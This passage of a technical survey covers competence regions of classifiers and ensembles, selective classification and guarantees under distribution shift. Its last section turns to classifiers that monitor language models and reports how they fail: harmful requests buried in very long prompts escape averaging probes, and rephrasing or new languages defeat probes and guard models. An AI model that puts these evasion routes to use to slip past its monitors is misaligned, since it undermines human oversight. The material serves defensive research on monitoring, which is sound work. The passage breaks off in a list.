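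Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) counted shared errors directly in *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems*. They trained networks to recognise activities such as walking from the motion sensors in phones and other devices, with ten networks for each of 16 combinations of data set and network design. The ten differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The test data came from people not in the training data.

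Averaging all ten networks' probabilities gave 88.9% accuracy across the 16 combinations. For 94.6% of the inputs, at least one network was right. All ten were wrong on the remaining 5.4%, so selecting among them could not have helped there.

Lee and colleagues also compared how many other members agreed with right predictions and with wrong ones. Agreement helped to tell them apart, but no single sign identified errors perfectly. The recent designs therefore give disagreement a limited role. McFadden uses it to trigger a further check, and Lee and colleagues combine it with several other signs.

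### A condition on majority voting

Shared errors can make a majority vote worse than the average member. Suppose two members of a five-member ensemble are always right, and the other three are wrong about the same 20% of inputs. The average error rate is 12%, but the majority is wrong 20% of the time. At worst, the vote's error rate is almost twice the average, which happens in a large ensemble where just over half the members share all their errors and the rest make none.

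Theisen and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. For a random input, let W be the share of members that are wrong. The condition is that, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

The left side is the probability that a sizeable minority of the members is wrong, and the right side is the probability that a majority, but not too large a majority, is wrong. In the example with five members, W is 0.6 for a fifth of the inputs and 0 for the rest. At t = 0.4 the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.2, so the condition fails.

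Theisen and colleagues call an ensemble "competent" if it meets the condition. They apply the word to a whole ensemble over a whole distribution of inputs, not to one classifier at one input.

A competent ensemble's majority vote is never worse than its average member. On any input, a member drawn at random is wrong with probability W, the fraction of members that are wrong. When fewer than half are wrong, the vote is right, so it avoids W errors on average compared with the random member. When at least half are wrong, the vote can be wrong, which adds at most 1 − W errors on average. Adding up the competence condition over all values of t shows that the expected number of errors avoided is at least as large as the expected number added.

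How much voting helps depends on how often members disagree. With two classes, the error rate of a competent ensemble's vote lies between e − D and 2e − D, where e is the members' average error rate and D is the average rate at which two members disagree. If members are wrong 10% of the time and disagree 15% of the time, the vote is wrong at most 5% of the time. If they disagree only 4% of the time, the vote is wrong at least 6% of the time, so voting removes at most 40% of an average member's errors.

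The condition held in nearly all of Theisen and colleagues' tests, including those on altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Ensembles of BERT models violated it slightly on two of the seven language tasks, possibly because of random variation in small test sets. Random forests gained much more from voting than did networks that fit their training data perfectly.

The guarantee compares the vote with the average member, and the best member may do better than both. In seven of Lee and colleagues' 16 combinations, the best single network beat the average of all ten, although they used the test results to identify that network. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution on which the condition holds. An ensemble can meet the condition on ordinary parts and still be unanimously wrong about every class A part that arrives while the first sensor is stuck at 12.

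### Judging members by their own outputs

A fixed set of weights cannot always combine members well. Suppose that on one input, member P favours the wrong label by 0.4 and member Q favours the right one by 0.2. On another input, P favours the right label by 0.2 and Q favours the wrong one by 0.4. A weighted average gets the first input right only if P has less than a third of the weight, and the second only if P has more than two thirds. *BPE* proves more generally that, under certain assumptions, no fixed weights can correct every error that the members could correct between them.

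Dynamic selection avoids fixed weights by testing members on an input's neighbours. BPE (behavioral profiling ensemble) instead compares each member's confidence with what is normal for that member. After training, it adds random noise to the training examples and records the entropy of the member's output for each noisy example. The member's profile is the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S, where S is minus the entropy, so a higher S means higher confidence.

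For a new input, the system calculates

z = (S − μ) / σ,

limits z to the range from −5 to 5, and gives the member a weight proportional to exp(λz), where λ controls how strongly the weights differ. Suppose member P usually has a confidence of about 98% and now has 99%, while member Q usually has about 80% and now has 95%. If the standard deviations of S are 0.05 and 0.15, z is 0.8 for P and 2.0 for Q. With λ = 1, Q gets about three quarters of the weight, although P is more confident.

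This corrects for members that are always confident, but not for members that become confident outside their region. For the part at (1, 0), M1 is less confident than usual, at 88%, and M2 is more confident than usual, at 99.9999%. With λ = 1, M2 gets about seven times as much weight as M1, so the system mislabels the part.

In its designers' tests on 42 data sets, BPE averaged 87.17% accuracy, compared with 87.08% for the randomized reference classifier and 87.03% for a simple average of the members' probabilities. The ensembles had up to 13 types of classifier, excluding any that did much worse than the best one on a given data set. The improvement was consistent enough to be statistically significant, but it amounts to only about one or two more correct labels per thousand. With an ensemble of 40 decision trees, BPE reached 84.06% and simple averaging 84.00%, a difference that was not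 significant. BPE's main advantage over neighbour-based selection is practical, since it stores only two numbers per member and needs no search.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, judge a prediction by how much the classifier's probabilities could change before its label would. They limit each change by the factor by which it can alter the odds between any two events. If p1 is the probability of the most likely class and p2 that of the runner-up, the label can change only once this factor reaches p1/p2. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the robustness of the prediction is

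r = 1 − p2/p1.

With two classes, the robustness r depends only on confidence, so it ranks one classifier's predictions in the same order as confidence does. With more classes, predictions with the same confidence can differ in robustness. For example, r is 0.1 when p1 = 0.50 and p2 = 0.45, but 0.9 when p1 = 0.50 and p2 = 0.05.

Lassance and De Bock use r to choose between the two members that were most accurate on held-back examples. The system follows the more accurate member unless the other's robustness is greater by more than a certain factor. They tried two ways of learning this factor from the held-back examples. The "direct" version picks the factor that maximises the system's accuracy, and the "indirect" version picks the factor beyond which the less accurate member has the largest advantage.

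They tested both versions on 15 data sets with three tree-based classifiers. They then repeated the test after changing 5% of the labels in the training and held-back data at random. The table shows accuracy averaged over the data sets, and in brackets the number of data sets on which each method did better than always using the most accurate member:

| Method | Original labels | 5% of labels changed |
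|---|---|---|
| Most accurate member | 89.57% | 89.12% |
| Robustness, direct | 89.55% (10) | 89.22% (9) |
| Robustness, indirect | 89.60% (11) | 89.16% (12) |
| META-DES | 89.36% (10) | 88.91% (6) |

The robustness methods beat the most accurate member on most data sets, but their average accuracy is almost the same. Much of META-DES's lower average comes from a data set on spoken vowels, where one member was much better than the others. META-DES lost three percentage points there by switching away from that member, while the direct version lost 1.4 and the indirect version 0.4.

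Lassance and De Bock warn that r may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend correcting the classifiers' probabilities first. In the sorting example, r is 0.86 for M1 and almost exactly 1 for M2. The learned factor offers some protection, because the system learns to ignore M2 if the held-back examples come from M1's factory, where M2 makes many errors. But if M2 became unreliable only after a change of source, the held-back examples would not show those errors.

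### Confidence-based bagging and boosting

*Confidence ensembles* (Zoppi and Popov, 2025) uses confidence both to select members and to train them. In its "confidence bagging", each member is trained on a random part of the examples and features. For each input, either the members whose confidence exceeds a threshold vote, or a fixed share of the most confident members do. In the sorting example, a threshold of 0.9 would exclude M1 and keep M2, so this selection rule has the same weakness as following the most confident member.

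"Confidence boosting" trains the members one after another. Ordinary boosting makes each new member concentrate on examples that earlier ones misclassified. Zoppi and Popov's version concentrates on examples that earlier members classified with low confidence, whether correctly or not. After training each member, it raises the chance of sampling the examples that member classified with low confidence and lowers the chance of sampling the others. Because this step does not use the correct answers, the method also works without labels.

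Zoppi and Popov tested both methods on 23 data sets about network attacks, failing hard disks and faults in industrial equipment. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for random ones. Ensembles of 20 decision trees scored 0.804 with confidence bagging, 0.803 with confidence boosting and 0.791 with ordinary bagging. A random forest of 100 trees scored 0.796. The comparison favours the new methods, because Zoppi and Popov tried many settings for them and reported the best result on each data set, but used default settings for the random forest.

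A separate test is closer to the problem of inputs outside the competence region. Zoppi and Popov removed one type of attack or fault from the training data and measured how often the classifier still recognised it as abnormal. A single decision tree recognised 42.6% of these unfamiliar cases, confidence bagging 51.2% and confidence boosting 66.7%. Confidence boosting also raised the share recognised by random forests from 42.4% to 65.8%.

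These gains are much larger than those in ordinary accuracy, which suggests that using confidence during training helps more than using it only to select voters. But the measure ignores false alarms, so a classifier that called every input abnormal would score 100%. Neither method abstains, although Zoppi and Popov note that a designer could add abstention based on the members' confidence.

### Selecting members before running them

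All the methods so far run every member before deciding which ones may vote, which takes time and battery power on a phone. Lee and colleagues' system, MetaSE, keeps ten networks but normally runs only three. It relies on sensor data changing gradually. The system divides the data into short time windows, and a network that is wrong in one window is much more likely than usual to be wrong in the next, as long as the person continues the same activity.

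After the three networks have run, a small "rejecter" for each one determines whether its vote counts. The rejecter uses the network's class probabilities, whether its internal features are closer to the predicted class than to any other by Mahalanobis distance, and how often the network has changed its label over the last five windows. It also uses how many of the other two networks agree and how confident any disagreeing network is.

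If the system rejects a network, it chooses a replacement using a table built during training. For each network and each wrong label, the table records how often every other network classified the same examples correctly. Suppose network 4 labels a window "sitting" and its rejecter flags this as an error. The system finds the inactive network that was most often correct when network 4 wrongly output "sitting", and runs that network from the next window on.

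MetaSE averaged 89.4% accuracy over the 16 combinations, compared with 87.8% for three fixed networks and 88.9% for averaging all ten. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, MetaSE took 25.5 milliseconds per window, while the three fixed networks took 20.9 and all ten took 68.5. MetaSE was also more accurate in 15 of the 16 combinations than a version of KNORA-Union that ran three networks.

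If MetaSE rejects all three networks, it averages their probabilities anyway and runs the same three in the next window. Like McFadden's scheme, it gives an answer even when no active member passes its reliability check. If a fault made all three fail their checks for an hour, MetaSE would keep giving answers and would not switch to any of the other seven networks.

The rejecters more often accept a wrong prediction than reject a right one. Lee and colleagues replayed the tests and used the true labels to correct the rejecters' decisions. Rejecting every wrong prediction that the rejecters had accepted raised accuracy by 2.84 percentage points on average, while restoring the right predictions that they had rejected raised it by only 0.10. Lee and colleagues also caution that the rejecters, which learn from training data, may become less reliable when conditions change.

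For even smaller devices, *On the Instance Hardness as a Decision Criterion in TinyML Systems* describes a system that runs an ensemble only on harder inputs. A single decision tree first classifies the input. If the input reaches a leaf after only a few tests, the system treats it as easy and keeps the tree's label. Otherwise, the system finds the nearest of five cluster centres and runs the ensemble members assigned to that cluster.

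In preliminary tests on three small data sets, the saving came with some loss of accuracy. On vehicle silhouettes, letting the tree handle about 40% of the inputs lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 68.7%. On handwritten digits, letting it handle a third lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 87.5%.

The number of tests indicates how close an input is to the border between classes, not whether it resembles the training data. A tree for the sorting machine would need several tests for readings near x1 = 2 but very few for a reading of 12. The system would therefore treat parts from the stuck sensor as easy and label them without consulting the ensemble.

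## What can be guaranteed when inputs are arbitrary or chosen by an attacker

A threshold set from labelled data carries a guarantee only while future inputs come from the same source as those data. Broken sensors and attackers violate that condition. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold for any input. These guarantees instead assume that the true labels follow one rule from a known family, such as all straight-line boundaries.

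### Agreement among all consistent rules

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies systems that must never give a wrong label. Its system takes every rule in the assumed family that classifies all the training examples correctly. It labels an input only if all these rules agree on the label, and otherwise abstains. The inputs it labels form the strictest kind of competence region, in which competence is exactly 1.

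Suppose inputs have a single feature, and the training examples are negative up to 2 and positive from 5 to 8. If the true rule is a single threshold, with negatives below it and positives above, the threshold must lie between 2 and 5. The system abstains in that range and answers everywhere else. It can safely label an input of 100 positive, because every possible threshold is below 100.

Now suppose the true rule is an interval, with positives inside and negatives outside. The interval starts between 2 and 5, but it could end anywhere from 8 upwards. An input of 100 is negative if the interval ends at 9 and positive if it ends at 200. The system must therefore also abstain above 8, although it can still label −100 negative. The region depends on the assumed family as well as on the data. A distance score cannot capture the effect of the family, since 100 is equally far from the training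 examples whichever family is assumed.

The guarantee assumes that the family contains the true rule and that the training labels have no errors. The true rule is then one of those that fit the data, so a unanimous label must be correct, wherever the input came from. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no system guaranteed never to err can label more inputs. If a system labelled an input on which two fitting rules disagree, its label could be wrong, because either rule could be the true one.

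Coverage, unlike correctness, depends on where the inputs come from. For a family of N rules and m training examples, coverage on new inputs from the same source is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 20 rules and 1,000 examples, there is a 95% probability that the system labels at least 98.3% of inputs. For infinite families of rules, there may be no such guarantee. In one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples, the two classes lie on arcs that bulge towards each other. However many examples the system has, a straight line can separate a new point from its neighbours on the arc, so coverage is zero. If the inputs instead come from a mixture of bell curves, coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the number of examples grows.

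For linear classifiers, the system can decide whether to abstain without listing the fitting rules. It adds the new input to the training data as a positive example and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes, then does the same with the input as a negative example. If both versions are separable, it abstains.

The sorting machine does not meet the assumptions, because its classes overlap and no straight line fits all the training data. Wiener and El-Yaniv extended the approach to such cases in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Their method aims to match the best rule in the family on the inputs that the system labels. The exact version requires a search that is often too slow, so they approximated it with support vector machines. The approximation consistently did better than abstaining on inputs near the decision boundary.

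Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, applied the idea to inputs that an attacker has altered. A unanimous label is still correct for the altered input. If the user wants the label of the original input, the system also reports a "reliability radius", and the label is correct for the original as long as the attacker moved the input by less than this distance. In the threshold example, an input of 7 has a radius of 2, because the rules begin to disagree at 5. With intervals, the rules also disagree just above 8, so the radius is only 1. Earlier work on certified robustness guaranteed only that small changes would not alter the label. A classifier that labels everything positive meets that guarantee even when its labels are wrong.

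### PQ learning

A system that must never err may have to abstain on most inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a small error rate instead. In their model, PQ learning, the labelled training examples come from a distribution P and the test inputs from any other distribution Q. The true rule belongs to a known family and is the same for both distributions. The system sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to label.

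An attacker who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can send many copies of it, so a classifier that is right about 99.9% of ordinary inputs can be wrong about an entire batch. To notice the repetition, a system has to examine the batch as a whole instead of judging each input separately.

PQ learning limits the sum of two rates:

(share of inputs from Q that the system labels wrongly) + (share of inputs from P on which it abstains) ≤ ε.

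It sets no fixed limit on abstentions for Q, because the system should abstain on every test input if all are unpredictable. But the abstention rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

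1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training examples.
2. Search the family for a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the family consists of intervals and h labels everything between 3.5 and 9 positive. A batch of 1,000 inputs contains 900 that resemble the training examples and 100 with the value 100. The interval from 3.5 to 100 also fits the training data, but disagrees with h on 10% of the batch. With ε = 2%, the system abstains on every input above 9 and up to 100. If only one of the 1,000 inputs had been 100, the disagreement would have been 0.1%, which is below ε, and the system would have labelled that input negative, perhaps wrongly.

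The error limit follows from the search in step 2. The true rule also agrees with h on every training example. If h mislabeled more than 2% of the batch, not counting abstentions, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not stop. Each round removes more than 2% of the batch, so there are fewer than 50 rounds. Abstentions on P are rare because the system never abstains on a training example, and new inputs from P resemble those examples.

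A similar guarantee holds against an attacker who knows h, the true rule, the training data and the algorithm, and who replaces any number of test inputs. The system still makes few errors on the batch and rarely abstains on the inputs that the attacker did not replace.

The cost is mainly in data. It depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, because no interval can label three points in a row positive, negative, positive. With n labelled examples and n test inputs, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate on P at most ε*, with probability 1 − δ, where

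ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals, with 1,000 examples of each kind and δ = 5%, this guarantee allows errors on 79% of the test inputs, which is too many to be useful. With a million of each, the limits are 3.1% for errors and 1.5% for abstentions. Halving the limits takes about four times as many examples, whereas in ordinary learning it takes about twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families of classifiers, no algorithm can avoid needing these extra examples.

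The guarantee is much weaker when no rule in the family is perfect. If the best rule is wrong about 2% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee in general that errors on Q and abstentions on P both stay below 5%. The model also doesn't cover the sorting machine's stuck sensor, because no rule based on the readings can be right about both classes at a reading of 12.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. This version trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, and abstains when the second classifier clearly identifies an input as a test input. In one test set, half the images were near-copies of a few letters that the original classifier had mislabelled. With a suitable threshold for abstaining, the simplified version made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.

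They compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but does not see the batch, and report that SelectiveNet had an error rate of 77% on this set. That seems too high, since half the images were ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost always got right, so the figure may refer only to the copies. On another set, which mixed lower-case and capital letters, SelectiveNet abstained almost only on capitals and had an error rate of 0.8%. Seeing the batch therefore mattered for the repeated errors but not for this more natural change.

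### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

Rejectron has to find a best-fitting rule in every round, which is NP-hard even for some very simple families of rules. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for faster methods by letting the system refuse a whole batch. With high probability, the system must accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, and its error rate on the test distribution must be at most ε whenever it accepts. The test inputs may have any distribution.

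One of their methods checks how many test inputs fall where the rules that fit the training examples disagree. In the threshold example, it would accept a batch with few inputs between 2 and 5, even if 10% of the batch had the value 100. If the rules were intervals instead, it would refuse the whole batch, including the 90% of inputs that resemble the training examples, whereas Rejectron would abstain only on the unusual ones.

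Another method compares the averages of features, and of products of several features, between the training and test inputs, and rejects the test batch if the averages differ too much. These methods are fast for linear classifiers when the training inputs follow a bell curve, but not for every family of classifiers. For convex sets in d dimensions, ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √d, while testable learning takes time exponential in d. With 100 features, ignoring constants, ordinary learning would take 2^10 steps and testable learning 2^100.

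In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that refusing whole batches is as hard as choosing which individual inputs to refuse if nothing is known about the training or test distribution. A system that refuses a batch has detected some difference between training and test inputs. Their construction uses many such weak signals to divide the feature space into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs, and uses the system's own classifier in regions where the system accepts.

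The equivalence also means that a hardness result for PQ learning applies here. A fast general method for linear classifiers would solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. The paper shows how to avoid this obstacle when, before seeing the test batch, a system can obtain the true labels of inputs it chooses.

Knowing the training distribution also helps, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) used such an assumption to give the first efficient PQ algorithms for several families. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made PQ learning faster for many families. For boundaries described by quadratic polynomials of d yes-or-no features, it reduced the running time from exponential in d to polynomial. The algorithm trains a classifier, then looks for a polynomial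 of the features that is much larger on average for test inputs labelled positive than for training inputs with the same label. It abstains where the polynomial is very large, does the same for negative labels, and repeats. Each round removes a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs.

The new method tolerates some label errors, but they weaken its guarantee. Suppose the best rule is wrong on about 1% of training inputs and 1% of test inputs, and the system may abstain on at most 10% of inputs like the training data. The guarantee then allows errors on up to about 21% of test inputs, because the bound divides the training error rate by the permitted abstention rate.

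### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must classify each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which inputs arrive one at a time and an attacker can insert any number of them into an ordinary stream. The system learns the true label after each input. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the attacker did not insert the input.

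*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and the family has a VC dimension of 2, it can process a million inputs with at most 96 wrong labels and an average of at most two abstentions on ordinary inputs.

The guarantees are much weaker when the system doesn't know the distribution. Against an attacker who plans all the insertions in advance, a system can limit wrong labels to about T^α and abstentions on ordinary inputs to about d·T^(1−α), where T is the number of inputs and the designer chooses α from 0 up to 1. Apart from constant factors, no system can do better for every family. If the designer makes the two bounds equal, each is about √(dT), or 1,400 in the example with a million inputs. Blanchard and colleagues also showed that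 nearly the same guarantee holds if the system learns the true label only when it does not abstain.

### The limits of learning from familiar inputs

The detectors in earlier sections usually learn only from familiar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this can be enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best rule in its family as the training data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

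Detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable in general if they can overlap with familiar ones. In the overlap, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, as in the rule of Franc and colleagues. Their share can't be learned from the training data, which are the same whether it is 1% or 50%.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the full conditions for learnability in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the work. Even when the two kinds of input never overlap, detection is not learnable if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension and its rules can accept infinitely many inputs. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem offers little practical reassurance. Fang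 and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. It showed that detection can still be impossible when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, even if the detector can use any rule and the number of examples it needs can vary between distributions.

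They also found that detection is possible if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. This is a nearest-neighbour distance rule, so the theorem helps explain why such rules work well on inputs that are very different from the training data. It doesn't help when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones, such as donuts that look like bagels. Detection is also possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the density of either kind changes smoothly.

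These results are compatible with the guarantees of PQ learning, because a PQ system is given the unlabelled test inputs and has to avoid errors rather than recognise every unfamiliar input.

### The gap to large networks

The guarantees are useful only if the training data rule out most of the assumed family, and large networks are too flexible for this. Suppose an engineer adds a new photograph to the training data with the label "cat" and retrains the network, then repeats this with the label "dog". A large network can usually fit either version perfectly, so under El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule the system would abstain on almost every new photograph. A trained ensemble compares only a few of the networks that fit the data, so its members can agree even when other networks that fit the data would disagree.

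The PQ bound is also too loose for networks. A linear classifier on the 768 features of ViT-B/16 has a VC dimension of 769. With a million labelled examples and a million test inputs, the bound allows errors on 60% of the test inputs, even if the features are fixed in advance. The actual error rate could be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Fast algorithms exist only for much smaller networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gave the first efficient methods for testable learning of neural networks. Their running time is fully polynomial only for networks with one hidden layer and a particular smooth activation function, and only when the training distribution meets certain conditions.

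### Attackers who know the score

Without such guarantees, engineers rely on detectors that accepted few unfamiliar inputs in tests. Even a very low acceptance rate gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one misclassified input that the detector accepts and can use it repeatedly.

An attacker who knows how the score is computed looks for an input that gets the wrong label and a score that passes the threshold. An image has thousands of pixels, so these two conditions leave the attacker great freedom in choosing pixel values. Because the score reduces the whole image to one number, many images that are nothing like real photographs also have acceptable scores.

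If the detector and the classifier use the same learned features, they can fail together. An image whose features resemble those of another class gets that class's label, and the detector scores it as typical of that class. The sorting machine has this weakness at (0, 30).

A PQ system also sets where it abstains only after receiving the attacker's inputs, whereas an ordinary detector's threshold is fixed before the attacker acts, so the attacker can adapt to it.

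### How detectors and specialists held up

*Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (Abbasi and Gagné, 2017) describes an early attempt at a defence, based on the observation that altered images of one class tend to fool a network into choosing only a few other classes. Each specialist in the ensemble learns to distinguish a subset of the classes, chosen using these confusions, and one generalist learns them all. If the generalist and every specialist responsible for a class vote for it, only their predictions determine the confidence. Otherwise the system averages the predictions of all the members, which should produce a low confidence and reveal the altered image.

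The defence failed against an attacker who took it into account. In the same year, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported altered images on which the generalist and all the relevant specialists chose the same wrong class, giving the highest possible confidence. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity* (2020) argued that such images are hard to produce for an ensemble of specialists, because they must fool many members at once. But the 2017 result shows that an attacker can sometimes produce them, so the ensemble's protection is not guaranteed.

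Recent detectors have the same problem. *TriScore* (2026) combines several signs that an image is unfamiliar. Its developers measured how many altered images were both misclassified and undetected at the usual 95% threshold:

| Network | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
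| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T, which looked safest against attackers who ignored the detector, was the least safe against attackers who took it into account, so a test with uninformed attackers can be badly misleading. Several standard scores, including softmax confidence, also missed at least 99% of the images designed to evade TriScore. TriScore's developers state that it is not robust to this kind of attack.

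Training on altered examples helps only partly. *RODEO* (2025) measured how often a detector ranks an unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a familiar one. On a task based on CIFAR-10, a detector without such training scored 93.1% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack, so the attack made it rank essentially every pair wrongly. With the training, it scored 87.4% and 70.2%. The benefit was much smaller on photographs of industrial products, where even the trained detector fell from 61.5% to 14.9% under attack.

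The training also has to cover both classification and outlier detection. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with points in a plane that form two known classes and two groups of outliers. A perfectly robust solution exists, but training the classifier to withstand altered examples of the known classes does not make its detection of outliers robust. The training must include altered outliers too.

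## Competence regions of classifiers that monitor language models

Companies that run large language models often add a classifier, called a monitor, to catch harmful requests and harmful behaviour by the model. A monitor takes as input the user's prompt, the model's response or the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing the text). If the monitor labels a conversation unsafe, the system can block the response or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

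Some monitors, called guard models, are language models trained to output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier, often linear, that uses the monitored model's activations as its features. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe takes very little extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, while a second language model of similar ability can double the compute.

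A monitor has a correct label for every harmful conversation, "unsafe", whereas ImageNet's list had none for the donut photographs. But developers can collect training examples only of the failures they know about, so they cannot measure a monitor's competence on failures that nobody foresaw.

### Longer inputs, new sources and new languages

Even a familiar kind of harmful request can fall outside a monitor's competence region if its form changes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but some test prompts had a harmful request before, after or inside a large body of code and were up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

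| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

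The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up 5% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.005% of a million-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. Using the highest scores avoids this problem. But a million tokens offer many chances for a harmless one to score high, which probably explains the false alarms in the third row. Averaging over ten tokens at a time worked much better, and so did training on long prompts, although that made training 22 times as expensive. Both fixes depended on knowing in advance that length would be a problem.

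A change in the source of the prompts can reduce accuracy as much. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of harmless ones. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On two other collections of harmful prompts, they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts as harmful.

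To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues kept the phrasing of each prompt but replaced the harmful part with something harmless, such as "bomb" with "bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When the researchers also changed the phrasing in two of the collections, the probes accepted at least 83% of the prompts. The probes had mostly learned the style of the harmful prompts. They had also learned alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer process.

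Part of this failure may come from taking all the training examples for each label from a single source, since a probe can then succeed by recognising the source. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on WildGuardMix, a more varied collection, transferred relatively well to three other data sets. It attributes the false alarms on those data sets mainly to different definitions of harm. If so, the data sets differed from WildGuardMix in how they labelled text as well as in the text itself.

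*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that detect falsehoods. Each probe was nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lying ranked true and false examples of other kinds in the wrong order about 72% of the time. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models could tell if an assistant had followed a written policy, first in English and then in ten African languages. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, fell from 97.3 in English to 78.3 in the African languages, and the larger version fell from 95.1 to 52.0. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, scored 58.3 in English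 and 60.9 in the African languages, which was more consistent than the smaller OpenAI model but lower in both tests. Translation errors may explain some of the losses, although Abdullahi and colleagues discarded translations with low quality scores.

Training on more languages does not always help. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that probes performed near chance on requests that mixed languages, and that retraining on ten languages left average performance almost unchanged. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own guard model, warns that a classifier can learn to treat a language as a sign of harm if that language appears in the training data mainly to disguise harmful requests. The model's designers therefore included both harmful and harmless examples across 46 languages.

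### The MOOD benchmark

Testing a monitor on a new kind of harm is harder. Developers have trained existing guard models on very large safety datasets, so researchers would first have to find failures missing from those datasets. Developers would then probably add those failures to the next version's training data, and the test would soon be out of date.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), provides 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A language model wrote the responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model graded how harmful they were. Seven test sets contain failures that the training data exclude.

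As a check, another model searched samples of the training data for each failure. It flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations and each of the other six failures in at most 4%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the checking model. The general text used to train the underlying language models may still have included descriptions of such failures, but they argue that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mostly from later training.

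They compared a guard model alone with several additions:

- An ensemble of five guard models uses the highest of their scores.
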